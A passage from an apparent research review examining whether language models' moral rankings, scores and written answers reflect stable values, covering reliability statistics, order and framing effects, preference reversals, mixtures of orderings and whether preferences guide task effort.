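α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σₜ²)

Here k is the number of runs, σᵢ² is the variance of the scores within run i, and σₜ² is the variance of the outcomes' total scores over all the runs. Alpha is 1 if every run gives the same scores and about 0 if the runs are unrelated.

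For the rankings they used Kendall's W:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of runs and n the number of outcomes. To find S, add up each outcome's ranks over all the runs, then add up the squared differences between these totals and their average.

| Model | Alpha (scores) | Correlation between two runs' scores | Average W (ranks) | Lowest W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 0.972 | 0.86 |
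| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 0.945 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.989 | 0.90 | 0.931 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.991 | 0.92 | 0.897 | 0.54 |
| o3-mini | 0.986 | 0.88 | 0.881 | 0.68 |
| Phi-4 | 0.982 | 0.85 | 0.871 | 0.46 |

The third column is calculated from alpha, assuming that the scores are about equally spread out in every run. Alpha describes the average of all ten runs, which is steadier than any single run, so Phi-4's alpha of 0.982 corresponds to a correlation of 0.85 between two single runs. That is still high, partly because the libertarian outcomes score so far below the others that two runs will correlate well if both just give those outcomes low scores.

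Kendall's W is also a poor guide to whether a model has settled on a *most* moral outcome. Suppose the care and utilitarian outcomes swap first and second place in half of the ten runs while the other three keep their ranks. The rank totals are then 15, 15, 30, 40 and 50, so S = 950 and W = 0.95. The model picks each of the two outcomes as most moral half the time, yet five of the six models have a lower average W. If a model always ranked the libertarian outcome last and shuffled the other four at random, W would still be about 0.55. In their least stable scenarios, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 scored no higher than that.

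Almost 90% of the low W values came from medium and long scenarios. The scores matched the written answers best on the long versions, where the rankings were often least stable.

Even perfect alpha and W values would show only that a model gives the same answer to the same prompt. O'Doherty and colleagues don't mention shuffling the outcomes between runs. If they didn't shuffle them, a model that favoured whichever outcome came first would favour the same one in all ten runs, and this would raise both statistics.

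Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how much variation in models' answers is missed by only repeating the same question. The study tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, and its main analysis used 18 established moral dilemmas. Each dilemma offers a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and keeping to the rule. The models rated both options in 24 versions of the question, which varied the scale, whether high numbers were good or bad, and whether the question was about what is acceptable, what is right or what one should do.

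In the median configuration, 9.8% of the variation across versions of the question came from random differences between repeats, and the rest came from the versions themselves. In 40% of cases, the model gave identical ratings every time Huang repeated a question. Ten runs of one prompt can therefore look very consistent while missing most of the variation across versions.

Repeating the question on another day can also give a different result. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The prompt named the problem and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" On March 5, 30% of GPT-4o's 1,000 replies were yes. Nine days later, 14% of 100 replies from the same model version to the same prompt were yes.

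That gap is more than four times its standard error, so chance probably doesn't explain it. The replies were stable within each session, so ten runs on either day alone would not have revealed the problem. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed a safety filter outside the model, but couldn't confirm this.

### Changing the order or labels of the options

STONIC found that the order of the options affected forced choices in every configuration with enough data. Oh and Demberg varied order, labels and formatting, using dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. They presented each dilemma in 16 forms. Some swapped the two cases, some added a separator such as three hash signs, and half used "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Most of the prompts asked which case was better for autonomous driving, so the question was not explicitly about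 morality.

Llama-3.1-70B was the most consistent of the four models tested this way, but changing only the labels still changed its answer in 20% of dilemmas. It gave the same answer to all 16 forms in just 12.6% of dilemmas, compared with 1.3% for Llama-3-8B and almost none for the other two models.

Giving the same answer 16 times is a strict test, which helps explain those poor figures. A model that guessed would pass it once in 32,768 dilemmas. If Llama-3.1-70B had changed its answer at its average rate of 21% independently in each new form, it would have passed in about 3% of dilemmas. It passed in 12.6%, so the changes must be concentrated in some dilemmas, while its answers to others are fairly stable.

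Dilemmas whose two options differ in only one respect confirm this. For each dilemma, Oh and Demberg compared three answers, one to the original prompt and one to a changed prompt under each of two sets of labels, and counted a disagreement unless all three matched. Llama-3.1-70B's average disagreement rate was 16% when the choice was between humans and pets, 22% for more against fewer lives, 59% for young against old, and 70% for men against women. Random answers would disagree 75% of the time.

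Oh and Demberg conclude that such models can't reason reliably about moral dilemmas. This seems too strong for the gender cases. A model that has no moral preference between saving a woman and saving a man still has to name one of them, and its answer may then depend on how the cases are labeled. The changes in the human-and-pet cases are a more serious failure. Nearly half of these changes came from one variant, which listed "Case 2" before "Case 1" and changed the answer in 54% of the human-and-pet dilemmas. The other six variants changed it in 4 to 31%.

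### Whether the choices fit any ranking

Order can also affect whether a model's choices form a ranking. A ranking requires *transitivity*, which means that if a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it must also judge A worse than C. Wasson, Song and colleagues tested this in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), using short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats or an ambassador mocking his own country abroad. Each described a violation of one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity.

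The team tested all 21 pairs of the seven principles with six sets of descriptions, from the most to the least severe, and showed every pair in both orders. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick chose the morally worse situation in each pair without reasoning first. The team recorded the probability that each model assigned to answering "1" or "2" instead of sampling many replies. Five models, six sets and two orders gave 60 groups of choices to test.

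| Test | What the choices must fit | Groups that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility model | One ranking, with the worse situation chosen at least half the time in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| High certainty model | The same, but at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| General random utility model | A mixture of rankings, with the model using a different one at different times | 13 of 60 |

Passing the first test in 36 of 60 cases is far better than chance, though Wasson and colleagues emphasise the failures. Only 0.24% of the possible patterns of choices among seven options are transitive, so a model that decided every pair by coin flip would pass about once in 400 tries. The low number for the second test suggests that many of the rankings include options that are nearly tied.

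Reversing the order of the two situations changed the ranking, or the places where transitivity failed, in 26 of 30 sets. This count includes both small and large changes. In the most severe set, GPT-5.2 only swapped sanctity and authority, which are next to each other near the bottom of the ranking, and its two rankings correlate at 0.96. In the fourth set, Grok's two rankings correlate at −0.86.

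Gemini, Grok and Llama 4 produced eight complete rankings with the order reversed, and physical care is in the bottom three of all eight, although it is usually near the top. In the fifth set, Gemini's ranking under the original order is identical to GPT-5.2's, and its ranking under the reversed order is almost exactly the opposite. A habit of choosing the first situation could cause such large reversals, but it would be unlikely to also reproduce GPT-5.2's ranking. A scoring error that credited some answers to the wrong situation would explain both results. Other researchers can check for such an error using the probabilities the team has published.

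GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek showed no such reversals, but their results differed between the two orders in eight of 12 sets. The order effect is therefore probably real, even if 26 of 30 is an overestimate.

The ends of the rankings were steadier than the middle. Among the 36 complete rankings, physical care came first or second in 28, and authority and loyalty took the last two places in 20. Sanctity came first in some rankings and last in others. But people had rated the physical-care violations as worse than the loyalty violations in every set, so the ends may have been steady because of how severe the examples were, rather than which principles the models favour.

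When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all six sets and both orders, four of the five models had a complete ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. They call this an artefact and write that the averaged rankings match none of the individual ones, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to both of its rankings for the fourth set. Averaging over both orders is a standard way to cancel out order effects, though it is misleading to present the average as the ranking a model would give in any single case.

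### Changing the words of the question

A model that approves of a course of action should answer yes when asked whether it approves and no when asked whether it opposes it. Models often give the same answer to both questions. Huang separated three possible causes: a preference for the word "yes" or "no", a preference for the answer printed first or last, and a preference for the affirmative answer regardless of what the question asks or how that answer is labelled.

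These effects vary greatly in size between models. On a scale where −1 means always answering no to both questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with reasoning switched off. The word "no" itself accounted for −0.70 of that score and its position for −0.21. Switching reasoning on moved the score about 0.70 closer to zero.

GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning, scored −0.08, which would pass an ordinary check. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with "A" and "B" and balanced their order, Luna favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42 across the "approve" and "oppose" questions. When Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with two full questions about opposite actions, the effect shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero.

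Huang summarises a model's sensitivity with two numbers, *m* for its susceptibility to framing and *s* for its decisiveness. The probability of choosing the greater-good course is

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's stance, θ, comes from its ratings of the two courses and runs from −1 (firmly for the rule) to 1 (firmly for the greater good). The sign before *m* is plus when choosing the greater-good course means saying yes and minus when it means saying no. A small *s* means that the model switches sharply from one course to the other as its stance changes.

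For Claude Opus 5 without reasoning, *m* is −0.229 and *s* is 0.218. In an evenly balanced dilemma (θ = 0), the formula predicts that Opus 5 will choose the greater-good course 26% of the time if that means saying yes and 74% of the time if it means saying no. When θ is 0.8, the figures are 93% and 99%. The framing effect is equally strong in both cases, but it changes many more answers when the dilemma is closely balanced.

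A model can therefore look robust because a test contains few close calls. Gemini 3 Flash had an overall framing effect near zero, but only three of its 18 dilemmas were close. In O'Doherty and colleagues' experiment, the average scores for care, virtue and utilitarian outcomes lie within about three points of each other. If many of the individual dilemmas were that close, a small change in wording could reorder these top three frameworks while the libertarian one stayed last.

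Some changes of wording also change the question. Himmelreich's trolley prompt asked what the user should do, and 69% of GPT-4o's replies in the second session were refusals or gave no clear answer. GPT-4o said yes every time when Himmelreich described the case instead of naming it, and 99% of the time when the prompt asked whether pulling the lever is "morally permissible". The original 14% was a poor measure of how utilitarian the model was, because it mostly reflected how often GPT-4o avoided giving advice.

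An action can be permissible without being what someone should do, although Himmelreich treats prompts about the two as equivalent. In the footbridge version, where stopping the trolley requires pushing a person to their death, GPT-4o-mini almost never answered that the user should push, but it answered yes 92% of the time when asked whether pushing was permissible. Those answers could be consistent, but GPT-4o-mini also answered yes to the trolley question when the prompt swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so it may be biased towards the word "yes". Which outcome is "most moral" is a third question, and a model could reasonably answer all three differently.

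### Changing the task around the question

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task a model is doing affects its judgments. Five models compared pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. They could reason for up to 768 tokens (several hundred words) before choosing.

One experiment had the models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which is more democratic or has the more interesting culture. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, significantly changed its choices in 5% of tests, about what chance alone would produce. Paraphrasing the prompt did so in 10% of tests, and changing the task did so in 37%. A measure can therefore pass the usual robustness checks and still change when the model is given a different task.

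The other experiment repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, money gained, animals saved and nuclear war. The models said which outcome they preferred, not which was more moral. Rankings from different tasks were highly correlated (0.96 on average), but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks.

Both results can be true because the list contains extremes. Any ranking that puts curing Alzheimer's near the top and nuclear war near the bottom will correlate well with another that does the same. Within the human-life category, where the outcomes are much more alike, the average correlation was 0.88. For Qwen3-30B, the correlation fell to 0.42 for the two tasks that differed most.

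The sizes of the preferences varied more between tasks than their order did. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was about 2.5 times as large in one task as in another. Some rankings also changed. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions. It did so for none of the regions in the neutral, news and Reddit versions.

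Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model's values are defined only within a context. An alternative is that the model's priorities stay the same across contexts, but it predicts what a Reddit user or a student would want to write. The team acknowledges that its experiments can't distinguish these explanations. The difference may not matter much to someone reading the resulting essay, but it matters for deciding what a ranking measures.

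### How steady are written answers?

The alpha and W figures in O'Doherty and colleagues' paper cover only scores and rankings. Estimating how closely these could match the written answers also requires knowing how much a model's "most moral" outcome varies when someone repeats or rewords the request, and none of the results above include that figure. Nair and Wang sampled ten long answers per prompt and found that the values in them varied, but their prompts asked for arguments rather than the most moral outcome.

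Huang's study comes closer, and its results are fairly encouraging. The models read a dilemma and its two courses of action, then stated a decision in their own words. The request had 12 versions, including one that asked what the model would do. A second model recorded which course each reply supported. Of about 23,000 replies, 97.5% clearly favoured one course, and two models from different developers almost always agreed on which. In the median configuration, the decisions correlated at 0.87 with the ratings of the same dilemmas.

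Free text and ratings can agree well when both questions are asked in many versions. However, the models chose between two courses of action they had just read, and Huang measured only which one they favoured. An outcome that a model writes itself can combine several moral frameworks, and its value profile also contains labelling errors, so it will probably be less reliable.

Trhlik and colleagues had nine models each write 2,500 longer texts on 100 topics across the five contexts, then scored the texts for emotions and personality traits rather than moral values. The order of the models on each trait changed with the context, with an average W of 0.66. But the models' scores were usually less than a percentage point apart, so tiny changes were enough to reorder them.

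Researchers could measure the reliability of written "most moral" outcomes fairly easily. They could ask for each outcome ten times in each of five wordings, then have the same labellers rate all the answers without seeing the prompts. Differences between ratings of answers to the same wording would show random variation, and differences between the average ratings for each wording would show how much the wording matters. Rating some answers twice would show how much of the variation comes from the labellers.

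Averaging more answers would also make the comparison with rankings fairer. If one answer has a reliability of 0.4, the average of ten has a reliability of (10 × 0.4) / (1 + 9 × 0.4), or about 0.87. The highest correlation to expect with a measure whose reliability is 0.9 would then rise from 0.60 to about 0.88. But ten answers to the same wording would share whatever bias that wording introduces, so at least some of the extra answers should come from different wordings.

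## What the disagreements say about stable values

Averaging more answers reduces random error, but it can't remove a difference that the method itself produces. If a model's rankings and written outcomes still disagree after averaging, there are four main explanations. The model may have one stable ordering of outcomes, which each method measures imperfectly. It may have no ordering until a question leads it to form one. It may have several orderings that it uses in different contexts. Or its answers may follow the conventions of a kind of text, such as a policy memo, without expressing any values.

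More than one of these can be true of the same model, but they make different predictions. Existing experiments test some of those predictions.

### One ordering, measured with error

A model may order the five drought outcomes the same way under every method, with the methods differing only in how clearly they show that order. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests models as booking agents, found this pattern in choices unrelated to morality. The researchers showed six models the same offers in several formats. They replaced prose with data records, listed the price first, described the client, or had the model reason before answering. These changes affected the strength of a model's preferences but not their direction.

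A short formula captures the difference:

P(x over y) = σ(λ(uₓ − uᵧ))

Here uₓ and uᵧ are the values of the two options, σ is the logistic function and λ depends on the format. If x is worth one unit more than y, the model picks x 62% of the time when λ is 0.5 and 88% when λ is 2. The figure stays above 50% for any positive λ.

If a model has stable values and reliably ranks the care outcome above the utilitarian one under one method, no other method that asks the same question about the same two outcomes should reliably reverse that order. A reliable reversal would refute this prediction, but weak correlations would not, since measurement error can cause them.

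A disagreement suggests unstable values only if the model was answering the same question both times. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, the film rankings of four large models correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 across similar wordings of a question about which films the model preferred. When the models were asked to recommend films to a general audience instead, the correlation with the other rankings fell to about 0.3. That drop need not mean their preferences are unstable, because a critic can love a film and still not recommend it to everyone. What a town should do and which outcome is most moral may also be different questions.

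The school-essay result from Trhlik and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a single ordering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed the order of particular pairs of outcomes when it was given a writing task, even though the outcomes and the question stayed the same.

### Preferences that the question creates

Psychologists have found reliable preference reversals in people. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had people choose between bets and also put a price on each one. Here is a made-up pair of the kind they used.

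| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings | Price one person asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 90% | $10 | $9 | $8 |
| Long shot | 30% | $30 | $9 | $11 |

This person chooses the safe bet over the long shot, yet she asks for more money to sell the long shot. If the long shot is really worth $11 to her, she should be willing to buy it for $11, swap it for the safe bet she prefers, and sell that for $8. She would then have no bet and $3 less than she started with.

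Many participants answered this way, mostly in the same direction, so carelessness doesn't explain it. The usual explanation is that people naming a price start from the size of the prize and don't lower the figure enough for the risk, whereas people choosing focus more on the chance of winning.

The pattern violates *procedure invariance*, which requires two equivalent ways of asking about a preference to give the same order. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) reports another violation, involving two road safety programmes. One would cut annual deaths from 600 to 500 and cost $55 million. The other would cut them only to 570 but cost $12 million. About two thirds of people chose the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Someone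 who answered that the first programme would be as attractive as the second if it cost $40 million, for example, must consider it worse at $55 million. Nearly everyone's answers implied a preference for the cheaper programme.

The researchers concluded that people give extra weight to the more prominent attribute, here lives, when they choose, but trade the attributes off against each other when they fill in a number. Slovic (1995) generalized this in *The Construction of Preference*, arguing that people often build a preference while answering, using whatever the question makes salient, instead of recalling one they already have.

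Preference reversals don't prove that people lack stable preferences. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reproduced them with lotteries and with delayed payments. Participants chose the low-risk and quickly paid options well over half the time, but on average put a higher value on the risky and slow ones. The paper's theory predicts such reversals from how hard two options are to compare, and it correctly predicted that a change to the procedure would eliminate them for delayed payments. A person with stable preferences could therefore still show predictable reversals if one procedure makes the comparison harder than another.

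#### How far the comparison with people goes

The closest parallel to the two bets is when a model ranks and scores the same prewritten options. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 ranked utilitarian outcomes first more often than care outcomes but gave them a lower average score. Prominence might help explain this, because the number of people helped is an obvious thing to compare when choosing a winner. But this is only a possibility, since the figures would be the same if utilitarian outcomes often won narrowly and occasionally lost heavily.

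A written outcome that differs from the model's top-ranked one is not a preference reversal in the psychologists' sense. Their participants could see both bets throughout, while a model's lease-and-repair plan isn't among the options it ranks.

People naming a price can start from the $30 prize, but a 0 to 100 moral score offers no similar starting point. People may also remember their earlier choice when they name a price, and some try to be consistent. A model answering in a new conversation has no such memory, so researchers can ask it both questions thousands of times without one answer affecting the other. That should make reversals easier to establish in models than in people.

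People also judge one act right and say they would do another. *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* (Tassy et al., 2013) studied this difference. A father might agree that the last dose of a medicine should go to five strangers, and still admit he would give it to his daughter. His love for her explains the difference without making his moral judgment unstable. Prompts given to models often mix the same two questions, what is right and what to do. GPT-4o-mini usually called pushing someone off the footbridge permissible but almost never advised doing it. Asking for the "most moral" outcome in both the ranking and the written answer rules out this explanation for a mismatch.

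The road safety experiment would be easy to adapt, and nobody would need to label texts or calculate value profiles. A researcher could ask the model how many households the utilitarian water plan would have to supply to be exactly as moral as the care plan. Suppose the answer is 300. In a new conversation, the researcher then has the model choose between the care plan and a utilitarian plan that supplies 400. If the model reliably picks the care plan, across many wordings and in both orders of presentation, procedure invariance fails.

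#### When the model would rather not choose

The evidence that models construct preferences when asked is stronger where a model must make a choice it would otherwise decline. When *Mind the Gap* allowed neutral answers, models gave them very often. Forcing a model to answer the same questions still produces a ranking, but much of that ranking may exist only because the model had to choose.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that some human values may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they aren't equal. A utility scale can't represent this, since two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If equal treatment and care for the sick are incommensurable, there is no underlying order for a forced ranking of the two to measure.

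Critics raised similar doubts in a long argument over Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering*. They wrote that a person who is asked which of two states of the world they prefer might reject the question's premise but pick an answer anyway, and that the answer might have little to do with what they would do in a real emergency.

One critic reran part of the experiment and asked GPT-4o-mini whether it preferred a stranger being saved from a terminal illness or receiving $30. The model sometimes chose the $30. It explained its choice as if it were comparing two pieces of good news, with no sign that taking the money would leave the stranger to die. When the critic rewrote the options so that each also stated who would die, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between people of different religions and nationalities.

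Mazeika could not reproduce the $30 answer. In his tests the model saved the stranger more than 95% of the time. He also argued that random utility models already treat an arbitrary forced choice as indifference. The rewritten options, he added, describe different states of the world, so their utilities can be expected to differ. He reported that the utilities were stable across phrasings as long as the model kept its default persona. But he agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that when they reasoned first, they valued lives in different countries much more equally.

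That concession matters more than the disagreement over $30. The order of very different outcomes may stay the same when the question is reworded, but the size of the gaps between similar outcomes depends heavily on how the researcher asks.

### Several orderings in one model

No single ranking fits the made-up cycle from earlier, in which care beat utilitarian, utilitarian beat libertarian and libertarian beat care, each by 20–10. Three rankings fit exactly if the model uses each of them a third of the time:

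- care, utilitarian, libertarian
- utilitarian, libertarian, care
- libertarian, care, utilitarian

Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that many real inconsistencies arise this way. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in every pair, with four wordings and both orders. The models decided which of two jokes was funnier, which US city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The people came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on dilemmas for self-driving cars.

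#### Testing for a single ordering

The team first checked whether one noisy ordering could explain the choices. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, a single ordering with equally noisy items requires A to beat C at least 70% of the time. The choices of GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model, broke this rule badly. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Such violations were too large to be explained by chance, even when the wording and order were fixed.

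Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single set of preferences can explain the choices. Their test doesn't quite establish that, because it assumes the same amount of noise for every item. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* lets the noise differ. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 8.5, 0.5 and 0.5. A then beats B 63% of the time and B beats C 84% of the time, but A beats C only 75% of the time. A beats C less often than B does, which violates the rule even though all three choices come from a single ordering with a high variance for A.

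Unequal noise can't produce a true cycle like GPT-OSS's, because in any pair the item with the higher mean wins more than half the time. A better test would therefore count only cycles that are too strong to be due to chance.

#### Fitting a mixture

The team then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings. For each comparison, the fitted model draws ranking *k* with probability πₖ and chooses option i over option j with probability

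αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)

where θᵢₖ is the strength of option i in ranking *k* and αₖ is the share of coin-flip answers. To test the mixture, the researchers left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. It did as well as or better than a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-life questions.

The effective number of rankings summarises each fit. It is 1 when one ranking has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads across more rankings.

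| Model | Whom to sacrifice | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 | 2.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The highest figures are doubtful because, in tests on artificial data, the fit reliably recovered up to four rankings but did worse with five, the most it allowed.

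A bigger problem for the moral interpretation is that the factual questions needed nearly as many rankings, with averages of 2.3 and 2.4 against 2.8 for the moral one. Differences over city populations can't reflect plural values, yet DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call the factual disagreements structured confusion and read the moral rankings as competing systems of value. But the moral rankings could also reflect confusion, since the statistics look alike in both cases and the team acknowledges that it hasn't validated the rankings independently.

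The human data are easier to interpret. About 59% of the weight went to a ranking that protects children and pregnant women, and 26% to one that protects doctors, executives and other law-abiding, high-status people. Gemma 4 31B had only one ranking, which resembled the first human ranking (a correlation of 0.68). Gemma 3 12B's rankings matched neither human ranking, and the two Gemma models' overall rankings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.06).

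Gemma 4 31B also fits the theory poorly. Its choices were significantly inconsistent too, but fitting the mixture produced only one ranking. Something other than multiple rankings must have caused those inconsistencies, perhaps unequal noise.

#### Does the context pick the ordering?

The mixture draws its rankings at random, so it can't show that context selects among them. If the wording or the order of the options determined which ranking was used, the inconsistencies should have disappeared when the team held both fixed, but they didn't.

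Other evidence for selection by context is stronger. One model can adopt personas with radically different preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two models to predict which of two tasks each model would choose. They found a direction in that activity that tracks the model's preferences as they shift across prompts and situations. A mechanism shared across personas could produce a different ordering for each one.

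The model may not store complete orderings. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) proposes describing models through smaller units called cognitive patterns, which are computations that particular contexts can activate and that influence what a model does. In the drought case, mentioning infants might activate one pattern and mentioning a budget another. The model's ranking of five outcomes would then depend on which patterns the case and the instructions activated.

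If context selects which values a model expresses, it should shift different measures of those values in the same direction. For example, if a school-essay setting makes a model's ranking more deontological, the outcomes it writes as "most moral" in that setting should become more deontological too. The rankings and written outcomes should also agree better within each setting than across settings. Nobody appears to have tested this.

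Researchers can also accidentally hide the fact that a model has several orderings. *Mind the Gap* takes each model's single most likely answer and treats the stability of the resulting rankings as a sign of genuine propensities. But if one ordering produces 60% of a model's answers to a question and another produces 40%, this method shows only the first ordering, however many times the question is repeated.

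### Following the conventions of a text

The most sceptical explanation is that a model writes whatever usually appears in a text of that kind. A policy plan covers who gets what and how many people benefit, so a written outcome looks utilitarian. In a ranking exercise, kindness and good character sound admirable, while selling water at any price sounds harsh. The mismatch would then come from the difference between the two genres. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* similarly warns that a model may be playing a persona and predicting how that persona would answer.

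This fits the results of O'Doherty and colleagues uncomfortably well. It also implies that a model's ranking should not help us predict what the model does when it is writing something other than a ranking.

Some evidence from inside the models points the other way. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a linear predictor trained on Gemma-3-27B's activity while it read one task at a time. On new tasks, the predictions correlated at 0.86 with utilities fitted to the model's choices between pairs. Information related to those choices is therefore present before the model is asked to choose. However, the researchers also got predictions from the pre-trained version of Gemma, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant, so the predictor may partly reflect the type of task rather than how much the model favours it.

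Another test is to have models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose, as *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) did with 20 models. The models avoided tedious work and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and these preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. They also favoured tasks whose ideal answers resemble what they write when writing freely, which the paper calls "leisure"-seeking. This is a rare direct link between free writing and forced choice, but a sceptic about stable values could also cite it, since a model that simply favours familiar text would behave the same way.

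### Whether a ranking guides what a model does

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices among policies and among lives saved, grouped by nationality, religion or animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

Next, the models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, the researchers promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. This outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the two texts without seeing the promise. The researchers also varied other parts of the competition prompt.

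| Version tested | Compared with | Share of comparisons won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make the greatest effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The interval in the top row is consistent with a small effect, but not with one as large as the others. Bigger gaps in utility didn't help overall, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. A preferred outcome hardly changed the texts. It added fewer than two words to the average failure report, while an effort instruction added 66.

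Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these rankings aren't desires that motivate the models. That seems right for effort, but a value doesn't have to act as an incentive. A translator may care far more about one charity than another and still translate equally well for both, because she is separately committed to doing the job properly. The effort instruction showed that the models had room to improve, but the translator might also stay late only when a client asks her to.

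The results for harmful causes also complicate the conclusion. Models wrote worse grant abstracts when winning would fund a harmful cause, even after the researchers removed refusals. The researchers had picked causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, and they treat the result as a response to an external cue. But an aversion learned in training that makes a model write a worse abstract still looks like a value guiding behaviour.

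Effort is also the wrong measure of what a model will recommend. In an earlier experiment, which Zhou and Ackerman describe as the closest to theirs, models gave donation advice in line with their measured preferences, but those preferences had mixed or no effects on task performance. In *Utility Engineering*, too, the largest models usually named their highest-utility outcome in free text. A ranking may therefore predict fairly well what a model writes without affecting how carefully the model writes it.

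### Which mismatches count against stable values

A single ordering, measured with error, best explains the extremes of the list. Models put libertarian outcomes last by rank, by score and in their writing, and no sensible rewording makes them favor nuclear war. A single ordering explains much less about the top of the list, where the care, virtue and utilitarian outcomes often score within a few points of each other and how the question is asked probably determines much of the order. Models clearly have different orderings under different personas, and probably for different writing tasks, but there is little evidence that they have several *moral* orderings under one fixed prompt. Text conventions can't easily explain models' donation advice or their poorer work for harmful causes. Those conventions could still produce much of the utilitarian lean in written outcomes, but nobody has tested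 this by asking for the same outcome in several genres.

A claim that a model's values are stable should also specify the role the model is playing. For example, a model that always protects the sick when it acts as an assistant, but never does when it plays a ruthless landlord, has stable values as an assistant. That may be enough for someone asking an assistant for advice.

Not every mismatch is evidence against even that.

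| Mismatch | Does it count against stable values? |
|---|---|
| The model writes an outcome that wasn't on the list it ranked | No. The best listed outcome needn't be the best possible one |
| The written answers have a different value profile | Hardly, unless the same labellers also rated the authored options |
| An abstract priority differs from a choice in one case | Weakly. The facts of the case can justify an exception |
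| Two nearly equal outcomes swap places when their order on the page changes | No. The model may be indifferent between them |
| A clearly better outcome loses when its position changes | Yes |
| The model ranks X above Y and scores Y above X, reliably and in the same dilemma | Yes. This is the closest match to the reversals in people |
| The model repeatedly rejects its own outcome for the same kind of authored option | Yes, if the question is the same and other models' versions of its plan also lose |
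| Choices form a cycle too strong for chance, with the wording and order fixed | Yes, against a single ordering. Several orderings could produce it |

In STONIC, most models preferred their own answers, so repeatedly rejecting them doesn't seem typical, although the averages could hide some cases.

O'Doherty and colleagues could test for reliable reversals in their existing data by counting the pairs of outcomes that a model ranked one way in at least nine of its ten runs and scored the other way in at least nine. If there are almost none, the gap between GPT-4.1's first-place rankings and its average scores comes from averaging across dilemmas. If there are hundreds, and most favour the utilitarian outcome in the ranking, the form of the reply is changing which outcome the model treats as more moral.
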